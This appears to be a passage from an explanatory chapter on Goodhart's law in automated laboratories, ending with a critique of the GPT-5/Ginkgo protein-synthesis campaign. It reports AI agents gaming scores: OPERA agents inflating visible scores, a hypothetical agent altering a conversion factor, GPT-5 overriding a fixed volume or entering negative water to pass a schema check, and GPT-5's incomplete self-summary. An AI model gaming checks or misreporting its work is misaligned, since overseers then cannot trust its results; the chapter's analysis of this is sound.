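*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. One hypothetical campaign can illustrate all four. A laboratory wants a mixture that produces as much of a certain protein as possible. The protein glows green, so the software maximises the brightness of each well.

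Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, which also produced the lucky readings in the colour-mixing campaigns. The brightest of many wells probably had a lucky reading too, so its yield is probably lower than its brightness suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy follows the aim over the tested range but not beyond it. For example, doubling the protein doubles the measured light until the detector saturates. Beyond that point, every well gives the same maximum reading. A successful campaign moves its samples into the saturated range, where the readings no longer distinguish a good mixture from a better one. *Embedded Agency* describes this failure as harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

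Causal Goodhart occurs when the software changes something that raises the reading without advancing the aim. Many fluorescent proteins glow more brightly in a less acidic solution, so software that controls the acidity can brighten the wells without making any more protein. Earlier data would not show this if nobody had varied the acidity. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

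Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. For example, a language-model agent trained to report high yields could change the factor that converts brightness into yield.

Of the four kinds of Goodhart problem, only the adversarial kind requires intent. The regressional and extremal kinds can arise from sorting a list by its readings and taking the top entry. The causal kind also requires something that alters the samples, but those changes can be random. Replacing a language-model agent with a simpler optimiser therefore removes at most one of the four problems. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set the adversarial kind aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to attempt it. An agent that writes its own analysis code, as the colour-mixing agent did, at least has the means to attempt it.

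### The luckiest of a thousand readings

The size of the regressional effect follows from a short calculation. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model is

M = G + noise

where G is the true value and M is the reading. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 candidates whose true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the instrument adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

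The readings then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best reading averages 3.24 × 1.12, or about 3.6. True differences account for 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the variance in the readings, so the true value behind the best reading averages only 80% of that reading, or about 2.9.

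If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the highest reading averages about 4.6, but the true value of the candidate that produced it averages about 2.3. With the noisier instrument, the highest reading is higher but the chosen candidate is worse, so a laboratory that compares instruments by their highest readings will prefer the noisier one.

Multiplying each reading by 0.8 (or by 0.5 for the noisier instrument) gives a realistic estimate of the candidate's true value. *Embedded Agency* suggests this correction, based on Bayes' rule, for regressional error. But it lowers all the readings in proportion, so the same candidate still ranks first. To choose a better candidate, the laboratory needs more accurate measurements. Averaging four readings of each candidate halves the noise. On the noisier instrument, this would raise the winner's true value from 2.3 to 2.9, but it would take 3,000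 extra measurements. A plan that needs fewer is to measure the top 20 again and judge them by the new readings alone, since luck helped the old readings reach the top.

### One artefact in two hundred

Some errors are the same in every reading. An impurity that glows green, for example, will brighten its well every time. Suppose one candidate in 200 has an error of this kind that adds 6 points to its reading on the same scale. Among 1,000 candidates, about five will have such an error, and the chance that at least one does is 99.3%.

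| Measurement of 1,000 candidates | Average best reading | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Noise of 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Noise of 0.5, artefacts in 1 of 200 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| No noise, artefacts in 1 of 200 | 7.1 | 1.1 |

In about 99 campaigns out of 100, the winner is an artefact. The last row shows why replicates hardly help. Random errors cancel when the laboratory averages its readings, but the artefact adds 6 to every reading and so to the average. Even an infinite number of replicates would make the winner only slightly better. Preparing a fresh sample removes an artefact caused by a bubble or a speck of dust, but not one caused by the candidate's own chemistry. Detecting that kind requires a second method based on a different physical principle.

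The number of candidates matters as much as the artefact. If the laboratory tested only 20, it would have less than a 10% chance of encountering an artefact, and its winner's true value would average about 1.5. If it tested 1,000, that average would fall to 1.0. An assay that a chemist has used by hand for years without trouble may therefore fail in the first week of an automated campaign.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied this effect mathematically in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Which form applies depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur, and harm is possible if they are common enough (if the gap has a long tail). Their proof concerns the limit of extreme optimisation, whereas the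 artefacts here have a fixed size. Between about 50 and 400 candidates, the example behaves like the strong form, because testing more candidates makes the average winner worse. The winner's average true value is lowest, at about 0.8, with 400 to 500 candidates, then slowly rises because the software is choosing the best of several artefacts.

### The circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an experiment that showed by accident that an optimiser needs no intelligence to exploit a proxy. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady electrical wave, at a frequency of 25 kilohertz. A genetic algorithm recombined wiring plans for ten transistors and favoured the plans that scored best. Programmable switches turned each plan into a real circuit, and a computer scored its output.

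A network of transistors almost never oscillates by chance, so when Layzell rewarded only oscillation, evolution had no partly successful circuits to improve. He therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, and added points for a steady frequency close to the target. Ten of 20 runs then produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were apparently picking up and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The scoring system sampled each output for only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn points.

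Other circuits depended on their surroundings in different ways. Some used the oscilloscope measuring them as part of their wiring and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some oscillators worked until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. All these circuits would have passed a repeat test on the same bench, but a test in another room with other equipment would probably have revealed the dependence.

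Protein engineers face a similar problem in directed evolution, in which they mutate an enzyme, test the variants, keep the best and repeat. Frances Arnold, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this method, and her colleagues are known for the rule "you get what you screen for". According to *Promiscuity‐Guided Enzyme Evolution via Substrate Multiplexed Screening*, most campaigns judge an enzyme by its activity on one model substrate (the molecule that the enzyme changes), although chemists often want an enzyme that works on many. Several research groups later tested the intermediate variants from such campaigns on other substrates. Some intermediates did better on these than the final variant, which means that later rounds had improved the enzyme's activity on the model substrate while making it worse on others.

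Nobody knows how often this happens, because it shows up only when someone retests the old variants. Self-driving laboratories have the same problem. They use a proxy because the real property is slow to measure, so they may never take the measurement that would reveal a failure. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to how common such failures are.

### Ada and the speed of charges

Ada, a self-driving laboratory at the University of British Columbia, used a proxy, and its designers had worked out in advance how that proxy could fail. *Self-driving laboratory for accelerated discovery of thin-film materials* (MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues, 2019) describes an effort to improve thin films of spiro-OMeTAD, a material that carries positive charges out of some solar cells. The team cared about mobility, or how easily the charges move. A valid measurement of mobility usually requires a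 complete multilayer device, but Ada made a new film every 20 minutes.

Conductance is quick to measure, but it would have been a bad proxy for mobility. A film conducts better if its charges move more easily, but also if it contains more charges or is thicker. Ada controlled the amount of dopant, an additive that creates charges, so it could have raised the conductance by adding dopant without improving mobility, which would have been an example of causal Goodhart.

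MacLeod and colleagues therefore used a ratio they called pseudomobility:

pseudomobility = conductance / absorbance

The absorbance is measured with green light, at about 500 nanometres, which the charged molecules absorb. If a film has twice as many charges or is twice as thick, its conductance and absorbance both double, so their ratio stays the same. If the charges move twice as easily, the conductance doubles but the absorbance doesn't change, so the ratio doubles.

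The ratio is valid only up to one molecule of dopant per molecule of spiro-OMeTAD. Beyond that, some molecules may lose a second electron, and the absorbance no longer gives an accurate count of the charges. Ada's search range ended at exactly this point, for reasons unrelated to safety. The limit kept the campaign where the proxy worked, which is a practical defence against extremal Goodhart.

Two campaigns of 35 films each, both finished in under 30 hours, found the same best recipe, with about 0.4 molecules of dopant per molecule of spiro-OMeTAD and 75 seconds of heating. Their agreement shows that the search is repeatable, but it is weaker evidence about mobility, because both campaigns used the same proxy and would share any error in it. The calculation assumes, for instance, that the films scatter little light, but some of the heated films had broken up into rough patches. MacLeod and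 colleagues planned to extend the laboratory to whole devices, which would allow a more direct test.

### Battery electrolytes in real cells

Dave, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) did run a test of this kind in *Autonomous optimization of non-aqueous Li-ion battery electrolytes*. Their robot, Clio, mixed three solvents and a lithium salt to find the mixture with the highest conductivity, which served as a proxy for fast charging. It ran 42 experiments in two working days. The researchers then tested six of its electrolytes, and a standard electrolyte they had chosen before the campaign, in small commercial pouch cells.

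The researchers chose six conductors: the three with the highest conductivities, and three others that conducted well but contained an unusually high or low amount of salt. Conductivity is only one of several properties that affect charging, so this variety gave them some protection if the best conductors failed for another reason.

Conductivity proved a useful proxy, since Clio's search for it led to better cells. After charging at a rate that would fill a cell in 15 minutes, the best cell with one of Clio's electrolytes delivered 13% more charge than the best standard cell, and the worst delivered 5% more than the worst standard cell. But the test used only about two cells per electrolyte, and the standard mixture was the only one Clio hadn't selected, so the results don't show that the best conductor makes the best cell. Dave and colleagues also caution that the best electrolyte for fast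 charging can differ from the best one for a long life, so a laboratory that wanted durable batteries would need to test the proxy again.

### Agents that see only a score

At least one experiment has measured how often language-model agents raise a score without improving the performance it is meant to measure. In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents three optical tasks: shaping a beam of light, reconstructing a surface in three dimensions from projected patterns, and recovering the phase of a light wave from interference fringes. The agents made their decisions in simulations, so the researchers knew the right answer and could hide it from them. The researchers counted every decision that raised the visible score by more than its normal variation without noticeably improving true performance.

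Agents that saw only the score made such decisions 23.6% to 39.0% of the time, depending on the task. Other agents also received residuals, numbers that measure how far the experiment departs from specific physical conditions. For the beam, one residual measured light outside the intended region. For the surface, others identified unusable depth readings and areas without coverage. With this information, the rate was 0.9% to 1.9%.

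In a separate set of 270 problems, agents with residuals reached the target and stayed there in 75.8% of cases. Agents using four other strategies did so in 33.9% to 60.1% of cases. In one of these strategies, agents received fake residuals, equal in number and similar in size to the real ones but unrelated to the experiment. The benefit therefore came from what the residuals measured, not merely from having more numbers.

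These results are arguably the closest of the cases here to adversarial Goodhart, since the optimisers were language models and half of the main experiment's instructions told them to put the score first. But ignorance explains the failures better than bad intent does, because agents with residuals were given the same instructions and rarely went wrong. An agent that sees only a score cannot know what the score leaves out. Residuals have a similar limit. Somebody must know which physical conditions matter before writing a residual for them, so there would be no residual for a glowing impurity that nobody had thought of.

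Automated microscopes rely on similar scores. *Rewards-based image analysis in microscopy* (2025) lists several, including low noise and the clarity of certain atomic features. Both are proxies for an image that answers a scientific question. A microscope that only minimised noise could score very well by imaging an empty part of the sample.

### Failed chemistry or a failed measurement

A proxy can also make a good experiment look like a bad one. These false failures attract less attention than false successes, because researchers rarely announce a low reading and so rarely have to retract one. They can still ruin a campaign by steering the surrogate model away from good recipes.

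*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. ÓPTIMA is a system in which language-model agents set up and supervise Bayesian optimisation. In one campaign it controlled a flow reactor that attaches a fluorine-containing group to a molecule. The first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero, and the instrument's software had marked the analysis as valid. Either the reaction had produced nothing, or the software had failed to find the product's peak in the spectrum.

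The operator asked ÓPTIMA to investigate. The agent fetched the raw data and confirmed that the instrument had completed all 32 scans. It then rebuilt the spectrum's scale, estimated the background noise, and looked at the region where the product should appear. It found no peak there, so the zero was real. Elsewhere in the spectrum there was a strong fluorine signal, probably from one of the starting materials or something derived from it. That signal made the result more convincing, because it showed that the instrument could detect fluorine in this sample.

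ÓPTIMA was also running a small program that flagged zero yields and would stop the campaign after five in a row, because such a streak would suggest a broken instrument. This is a sensible safeguard against a complete breakdown, but it would miss a fault that affects only every third sample.

In the other, less successful campaign, ÓPTIMA was looking for a mixture of ethanol and a detergent that would give a droplet a contact angle of 65° on a surface. The angle is small if the droplet spreads out and 180° if it sits on the surface as a perfect ball. The program recorded every failed experiment as 180°, the worst possible result. One failure was a recipe with 60% ethanol, which the robot could not mix from its stock solutions. The optimiser's next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Two later failures, at 30% to 36% ethanol, had recipes close to the best found so far. They failed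 because a lamp behind the droplet had moved slightly and the camera software could no longer find the droplet's outline, not because anything was wrong with the recipes.

Giving failures the worst score had worked almost as well as more elaborate methods in Hickman and colleagues' search for solar-cell materials, where a failure meant the material was unstable. Here it treated an impossible recipe and a faulty camera as the same kind of failure. The optimiser should learn to avoid recipes similar to an impossible one, but a failed measurement gives no information about the recipe and should be recorded as a missing value.

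When ÓPTIMA reviewed the results, it identified this mistake and proposed a new rule of repeating a failed measurement up to twice and recording it as missing if it still failed. The best angle, 67.8°, came from a final experiment with the most ethanol the robot could mix, far from the region where the penalty had kept the search. But a person had to find the lamp, because ÓPTIMA had received only a missing value and no camera image that might have explained it.

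### Drift

Instruments also change slowly during a campaign as lamps fade and sensors age. Chen and colleagues add that reagents age and room conditions change, and they warn that an agent can get worse over time if it assumes a fixed relationship between recipes and results.

Suppose that readings drift upward by 0.01 per experiment, on the scale where true values have a standard deviation of 1. Nobody would notice this from one experiment to the next, but after 300 experiments it adds 3 points, nearly as much as the difference between an average candidate and the best of 1,000. Because a working optimiser should find better samples over time, the rising curve looks like success. With downward drift, an early sample may keep the record even though later ones are better.

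In an ordinary experiment, scientists can guard against drift by testing the samples in random order. A self-driving laboratory can't do this fully, because each choice depends on earlier results, but it can measure the same stable reference sample at regular intervals. Measuring it after every 20 experiments would use about 5% of the campaign. If the reference reading rises by 0.2 between two of these measurements, the instrument has probably changed, and the software can correct the other readings. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, point out that a change in a signal can come from the sample, the apparatus or the measurement, and that a single score cannot show which part of an experiment failed. A reference sample helps to separate these causes, provided that the reference itself doesn't age.

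### What a narrow measurement misses

An accurate proxy can still hide the most interesting result of a campaign. In one of Ada's campaigns, the optimiser first settled on films with a lot of dopant and more than 200 seconds of heating. These films were good but not the best, and the optimiser eventually moved on. Its objective did not reward finding out why such unusual films worked at all.

Ada had photographed every film, but the objective did not use the photographs. These images showed that heat made films with a moderate amount of dopant pull away from the glass, while films with a lot of dopant stayed intact. MacLeod and colleagues had not expected this, since dopants generally make such materials less stable under heat. They hypothesize that this dopant is itself more stable than the material around it.

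If the laboratory had measured only pseudomobility, it would have recorded just a second-best recipe. With the photographs, the result became a finding about heat resistance, which matters for a solar cell that sits in the sun. The photographs took little extra time, and people could examine them after the campaign. A laboratory that saves whole images and spectra, and not only the number it calculates from them, can make such findings later if someone looks at the saved data.

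### Testing a proxy before the campaign

Many of these failures would show up in a day or two of tests before the first real experiment. A laboratory can proceed as follows:

1. Measure several samples that people already know to be good and several they know to be bad, each of them repeatedly. Drug-screening laboratories summarise the result as Z′ = 1 − 3(s₁ + s₂) / |m₁ − m₂|, where m₁ and m₂ are the average readings of the two groups and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. If good samples average 100 and bad ones 20, each with a standard deviation of 5, Z′ is 0.625. Values above 0.5 usually count as good.
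2. Run blanks, which contain everything except the ingredient that matters. A blank that gives a high reading reveals a signal from somewhere else, such as the container, the solvent or a nearby computer.
3. Plant an artefact. In the protein campaign, someone would add a green dye to a poor mixture, or change its acidity, and see whether the system reports a record. Xu and colleagues, the developers of OPERA, planted known failures among the strategies their agents generated, and their checks rejected all of them.
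4. Plant a fault. Someone can move a lamp or leave a well empty and check that the software records a missing value, not a zero or a 180.
5. Take the samples with the highest readings, measure the real property by the slow method, and check whether the two still agree.

The last step needs samples from the top of the range, because the correlation across all samples is a poor guide to how well the readings track true values among the highest-scoring candidates. In the calculation with noise of 0.5 and no artefacts, the correlation between readings and true values is 0.89 over all 1,000 candidates but only about 0.55 among the 20 with the highest readings. If one candidate in 200 carries the artefact, the overall correlation falls only to 0.84, which most laboratories would be happy with. Among the top 20, it drops to roughly −0.5, because the five or so candidates with the artefact have the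 highest readings but mediocre true values. A random set of 50 test samples would have only a 22% chance of including any of them.

Before a campaign, the top of the range may contain only the best materials from earlier work. The laboratory can add those that perform best in a short pilot run, and repeat the check whenever the campaign moves well beyond these materials.

The check should also test whether the proxy reproduces the values that make a result interesting. In another of ÓPTIMA's campaigns, the agent searched 1,512 molecules for an inverted gap, a rare reversal in the order of two excited states that makes the energy difference between them negative. Its proxy was a fast calculation. Möller and colleagues later compared the results with published values and found that the calculation ranked the molecules well but did not reproduce the inverted gaps. The best value in the campaign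 was still positive, at 0.223 electronvolts. The proxy would have passed a check based only on rank correlation, even though it could not be used to identify the property the agent was searching for.

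## A campaign examined step by step: GPT-5 and cell-free protein synthesis

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that a self-driving laboratory had cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed the experiments, and Ginkgo's robots in Boston ran them. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes the campaign in enough detail for a reader to examine its objective, proxy and limits. Smith, Wong and colleagues, who wrote the paper, all work or have worked for the two companies, which paid for the research.

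### Making protein without cells

Living cells make proteins by following instructions in DNA. In cell-free protein synthesis, scientists break open bacteria and keep the mixture of molecular machinery inside them, called the lysate. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with building blocks, salts and a source of energy. Researchers often use the method to test new proteins quickly, because they don't have to insert the DNA into cells and wait for the cells to grow. Manufacturers also use it to produce at least one cancer drug.

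The objective of the campaign was the lowest cost per gram of protein:

cost per gram = cost of one litre of mixture / grams of protein per litre

The test protein was sfGFP, an engineered jellyfish protein that glows green, so a plate reader can estimate the titre (grams of protein per litre) from a well's brightness.

*Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (Olsen, Copeland and colleagues, 2026) set the record to beat, at $698 per gram of protein. Its mixture cost $1,676 per litre and produced about 2.4 grams of protein per litre. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the mixture's cost. In the GPT-5 campaign, the robots followed protocols written by Ginkgo staff and dispensed the same volume of lysate and of DNA solution into every well. GPT-5 chose only the other ingredients, which cost little, so it could reduce the cost per gram mainly by raising the titre. In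 practice, the objective was close to making as much sfGFP as possible.

### Six steps in six months

GPT-5 designed one plate at a time. A plate has 384 wells, enough for 78 recipes with four replicates each, plus controls and samples of known sfGFP content. A program checked each design, the robots mixed and incubated the recipes, and GPT-5 received the titres before designing the next batch.

| Step | Plates | Recipes | Selection of designs | What was new |
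|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Scores from a second language model | GPT-5 had no examples or earlier data |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Scores from a second language model | Results from Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Scores from a second language model | Some reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | No scores | Web access, a computer, a rival's preprint, more data, new DNA, better lysate |
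| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No scores | Results from Step 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Scores from a rubric written by experts | The rubric |

Smith and colleagues give totals of 480 plates and 29,527 recipes, although the recipes listed for the six steps add up to 28,008. They also mention the totals in OpenAI's announcement, more than 580 plates and 36,000 recipes. A success rate calculated from these figures therefore depends on which plates are counted.

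The team took sensible precautions with the measurement. Each plate had its own calibration samples at 15 concentrations. Before each reading, the robots diluted the wells with buffered saline, which made the brightness more consistent and probably evened out differences in acidity. Staff further diluted the stronger samples from later tests to keep them within the calibration range.

Incubation was less consistent. Most plates spent 20 hours at 30 °C without shaking, but some were left for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy, and others spent six hours in a shaking incubator. GPT-5 did not receive the actual incubation times until Step 3, so before then it could have mistaken the effect of a longer incubation for that of a better recipe.

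### From plates to tubes

The robots screened recipes in 384-well plates, but the headline cost of $422 per gram comes from 2-millilitre tubes that people filled by hand. The plates therefore served as a proxy for the tubes. Smith and colleagues report results for six of their best recipes in 384-well plates, 96-well plates and tubes. The table lists these recipes as A to F, from cheapest to most expensive in tubes, with errors given as standard deviations.

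| Recipe | Cost in tubes, $/g | Titre in tubes, g/L | Titre in 96-well plates, g/L | Titre in 384-well plates, g/L | Cost in 384-well plates, $/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 422 | 3.04 ± 0.30 | 0.66 ± 0.12 | 0.29 ± 0.01 | 4,400 |
| B | 425 | 3.01 ± 0.27 | 0.86 ± 0.24 | 0.33 ± 0.05 | 3,900 |
| C | 430 | 3.04 ± 0.18 | 1.52 ± 0.32 | 0.72 ± 0.38 | 1,800 |
| D | 446 | 2.92 ± 0.19 | 1.31 ± 0.33 | 0.49 ± 0.05 | 2,700 |
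| E | 466 | 2.77 ± 0.19 | 1.28 ± 0.13 | 0.78 ± 0.58 | 1,700 |
| F | 470 | 2.75 ± 0.27 | 2.00 ± 0.49 | 0.53 ± 0.07 | 2,400 |
| Olsen and colleagues | 698 | 2.39 ± 0.28 | not given | about 0.25 | 6,700 |

The last column can be calculated from the others. For each recipe from A to F, multiplying the cost per gram in tubes by the titre in tubes gives about $1,300 per litre. Dividing that by the titre in 384-well plates gives the cost per gram in plates.

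The cheapest recipe in tubes had the lowest titre in 384-well plates, where it cost more than ten times as much per gram as in tubes. The two rankings are nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of about −0.7 (where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). If the team had tested only the winner from the plates in tubes, it would have reported recipe E at $466.

Oxygen probably explains much of the difference. The reaction needs it, and a tube exposes about five times as much surface per unit of liquid as a well in a 384-well plate. The robots also covered these plates with airtight foil and usually left them still, whereas the tubes were shaken. Olsen and colleagues found that switching from a gas with as much oxygen as air to pure oxygen raised the titre of their own recipe by 45% in a 4-millilitre reactor. Screening in 384-well plates may therefore select recipes that work well with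 little oxygen, and these may not be the most productive when oxygen is plentiful.

Six recipes are too few to prove that titres in plates are a poor guide to titres in tubes. If the two were unrelated, six pairs would still show a correlation this strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. The tube titres differ by little more than their errors, and the errors on the two highest titres in 384-well plates are very large. The table also leaves out recipes that did badly in both kinds of vessel, which can produce a negative correlation among the rest even if the two titres agree well across all the recipes.

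The plates were useful for finding good recipes, since all six beat the old record in tubes, but they were a poor guide to which of the six was best. Smith and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing a varied group of the leading recipes from Step 3 for further tests, and by giving GPT-5 the results from the 96-well plates.

The best recipe also depends on who will use it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) presents tolerance of low oxygen as an advantage, because automated laboratories work mostly in plates. Such a laboratory would run the recipe in 384-well plates, so the tube result matters little. Smith and colleagues call recipe C the most balanced. In tubes it costs $8 more per gram than A, which is well within the measurement error, and in 384-well plates it costs less than half as much as A.

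### One protein standing in for others

The campaign also used sfGFP as a proxy for other proteins, because few customers want sfGFP itself. Smith and colleagues tested recipe E on twelve other proteins. They could see six on a standard stained gel, which separates proteins by size, and detected nine using a light-producing tag attached to each protein.

This is a modest result, and it gives little information about recipe A, the $422 recipe. Some proteins are hard to make in any cell-free mixture, so making the same twelve in an older mixture would show whether recipe E was the reason the tag did not reveal three of them.

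Olsen and colleagues investigated this problem more thoroughly with their own recipe. They worried about "reporter bias" because sfGFP is unusually stable and easy to make. Their recipe made roughly twice as much sfGFP as the best older mixture, but at first it made less of two vaccine proteins and an antibody. They had to change the chemistry to help some proteins form the right internal bonds. After that change, only 11 of 23 other proteins reached higher titres than in the older mixture, while ten were about the same and two were lower, though the reagents cost less per gram for all 23.

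### What the validation rules let through

A schema test checked each design for the right layout, controls, replicates, available reagents and permitted volumes before any plate ran. GPT-5 produced about twice as many designs as the team needed, because some failed this test.

Each well was meant to hold 20 microlitres: 2 of a basic buffer, 2 of DNA solution, 5 of lysate and 11 for the ingredients that GPT-5 chose. The published code for the check, Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, includes an example with 16 ingredients and enough water to bring their total to exactly 11 microlitres.

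In one plate, GPT-5 tried to override the fixed 2 microlitres of buffer to make room for more reagents. The wells ended up with more than 20 microlitres, and the team then changed the schema to prevent a repeat. In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, Joy Jiao of OpenAI describes what seems to be the same incident differently. She says GPT-5 set the amount of water to a negative number to fit in as many new reagents as it could.

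In a hypothetical recipe, the reagents take up 13 microlitres and the water is set to −2, so the sum is still 11. A program that checks only the sum will accept the recipe, but a robot cannot dispense a negative volume, so the well receives 13 microlitres. A rule that no volume may be below zero would catch the error.

The two accounts also differ on when people noticed the problem. Smith and colleagues count the plate among the flaws they discovered after the experiment. According to Scientific American, the technicians saw the problem and ran the plate anyway at a slightly larger volume. That was a reasonable decision for a harmless mixture in a cheap plate. But if the magazine's account is right, people noticed a broken limit in time and let the experiment continue, which would be a bad habit in a laboratory with dangerous reagents.

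The other faulty plate resulted from a bug in GPT-5's code, which divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. Every well received only glucose and ribose, so none of the reactions produced protein.

Smith and colleagues conclude that serious design errors were rare, at two plates out of 480, or 0.4%. This is impressive for a model that designed thousands of recipes, and losing two plates hardly affected the campaign. But the rate covers only plates that had already passed the schema check, so it reflects the combined performance of GPT-5 and the check. It also counts only faults that made a plate invalid, so a valid plate full of uninformative recipes would not be counted.

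### Notebooks and scores

GPT-5 wrote notebook entries that explained how it had analysed the data and what it wanted to try next. Some were useful even though the reasons it gave may not have been the real causes of its choices. In Step 0, for example, it noted that replicates of the same recipe varied by more than 40%. Staff diluted some stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical variation on a plate then fell to 17%.

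By Step 1, there were so many entries and suggested reagents that staff asked GPT-5 to rank its suggestions, and it returned a list of 20. All six of the best recipes contain potassium phosphate and nicotinamide. The list ranked potassium phosphate third as part of a package with two enzymes, but only fifteenth as a buffer in its own right, and it left out nicotinamide. The omission did no harm, because GPT-5 tried nicotinamide anyway and the team bought every suggested reagent it could find on sale. But people who rely on a model to summarise its own notes see only what the model includes.

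In Steps 0 to 2, the team had a second language model score each design in the role of a senior scientist. Both high-scoring and low-scoring designs produced good recipes, and costs kept falling in Steps 3 and 4 without scoring. Smith and colleagues therefore could not establish that the scores identified better designs. The company's press release, as reposted by ManufacturingTomorrow, describes the scoring more favourably, as having "prioritized scientific rigor". A score that does not predict results is weak protection, but this campaign was a poor test of scoring because so much else changed between steps.

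At the end, GPT-5 also summarised what it had learned, with guidance from people who checked its figures. In Step 5, for example, recipes with spermidine (a molecule that helps to stabilise DNA and RNA) had a median titre of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without. But GPT-5 chose which recipes received spermidine, and may have added it to recipes that were better for other reasons. These titres also come from 384-well plates, and the recipes that were cheapest in tubes, A and B, contain no spermidine. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's explanations plausible but in need of further experiments. A simple experiment would be to make the same recipe with and without spermidine, in both plates and tubes.

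### Where the saving came from

The biggest improvement came in Step 3, when many things changed almost at once. GPT-5 gained access to the web, a computer and data-analysis software. The team also gave it much more information about each plate, and the preprint by Olsen and colleagues, which described the recipe GPT-5 was trying to beat. Staff had also just introduced a new DNA design and a better way of preparing lysate. Smith and colleagues credit the improvement to all these changes together. OpenAI's announcement links the record to the tools and the papers, but does not mention the new DNA and lysate. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* notes that the overlap makes the gains hard to attribute.

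The team could have separated some of these causes with little extra work by running the 78 best recipes from Step 2 on one plate with the new DNA and lysate. Any rise in titre would then have come from the new materials, because the recipes would have been the same.

Part of the final saving came from ingredients that GPT-5 apparently did not control. The mixture of Olsen and colleagues contains 30% lysate and 8.7 nanomolar DNA, whereas the six finalists contain 25% lysate and 5 nanomolar DNA. The smaller amounts save about $330 per litre. At the old titre, this alone would have reduced the cost from $698 to about $560 per gram, half of the total saving. (If the higher titre is counted first, the smaller amounts account for about two fifths.) GPT-5 still deserves some credit for this part, because using less lysate and DNA might well have produced less protein, and its recipes produced more.

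Another uncertainty is that the $698 comes from a different laboratory, and results from cell-free synthesis can be hard to reproduce elsewhere. When Olsen and colleagues remade nine older recipes, one with a published titre of 4 grams per litre gave only about 1. Their own recipe was more dependable, with titres within about 9% of each other at three sites. The 27% rise in titre that Smith and colleagues report is well above that variation, so it is probably real, but running the old recipe beside the new ones would have been a stronger test.

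Before GPT-5 saw the preprint, it had already suggested replacing nucleoside triphosphates, which are expensive building blocks for RNA, with cheaper monophosphates, and adding ribose and potassium phosphate. Olsen and colleagues had independently found the same ingredients to be important. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, considers this some of the strongest evidence that the model did more than a sophisticated search. However, three of the nine older recipes that Olsen and colleagues remade already used monophosphates, so GPT-5 may have learned the idea from the literature in its training data.

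Michael Jewett, who led the team behind the old record, told *Nature* that the new recipe is "broadly similar" to his own, Buntz reports. He also said it was hard to know how much his group's published work had helped GPT-5. Recipe A, for instance, replaces one of the monophosphates with guanine and ribose, a substitution Olsen and colleagues had described.

Scale is another possible explanation. Olsen and colleagues tried 1,231 recipes in about 175 hours of laboratory work, using a mixture of statistical methods and their own judgement. GPT-5's campaign tested about 24 times as many. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, based on an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, attributes the success to running experiments around the clock and pursuing many hypotheses in parallel, not to being smarter than scientists. Nobody gave the same 480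 plates to a Bayesian optimiser, so the campaign can't show how much a language model adds to a fast laboratory.

### After the announcement

Jewett was positive overall, telling *Scientific American* in March 2026, "Honestly, it's a pretty big deal." Some other researchers thought such laboratories might not be useful for experiments without a clear-cut measure of progress, according to Briefly's *Daily briefing*, a repost of *Nature*'s newsletter. Cost per gram is an unusually clear measure, but the choice of vessel still changed which recipe was best.

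Ginkgo Bioworks now sells a mixture based on the campaign. *CFPS Economy kit* lists it from $90 for 1 millilitre, the smallest size, and advertises titres of over 1 gram per litre. At exactly 1 gram per litre, that kit would make a milligram of protein, at about $90,000 per gram. This figure isn't comparable with the $422, which covers materials but not labour, equipment or profit. The advertised titre is more informative. It is a minimum, but it is only a third of what the best recipes achieved in tubes, and customers will be making their own proteins in their own vessels.

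## Recording why each experiment was chosen

Months after a campaign ends, a scientist may need to know why the laboratory ran a particular experiment. A decision record lists what the software chose, the options it chose from, the data and the rule or model it used, and who approved the choice. With a complete record, she can reconstruct the choice and see which experiments the software rejected. If a result turns out to be wrong, she can also find every choice that relied on it.

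### A complete entry for one experiment

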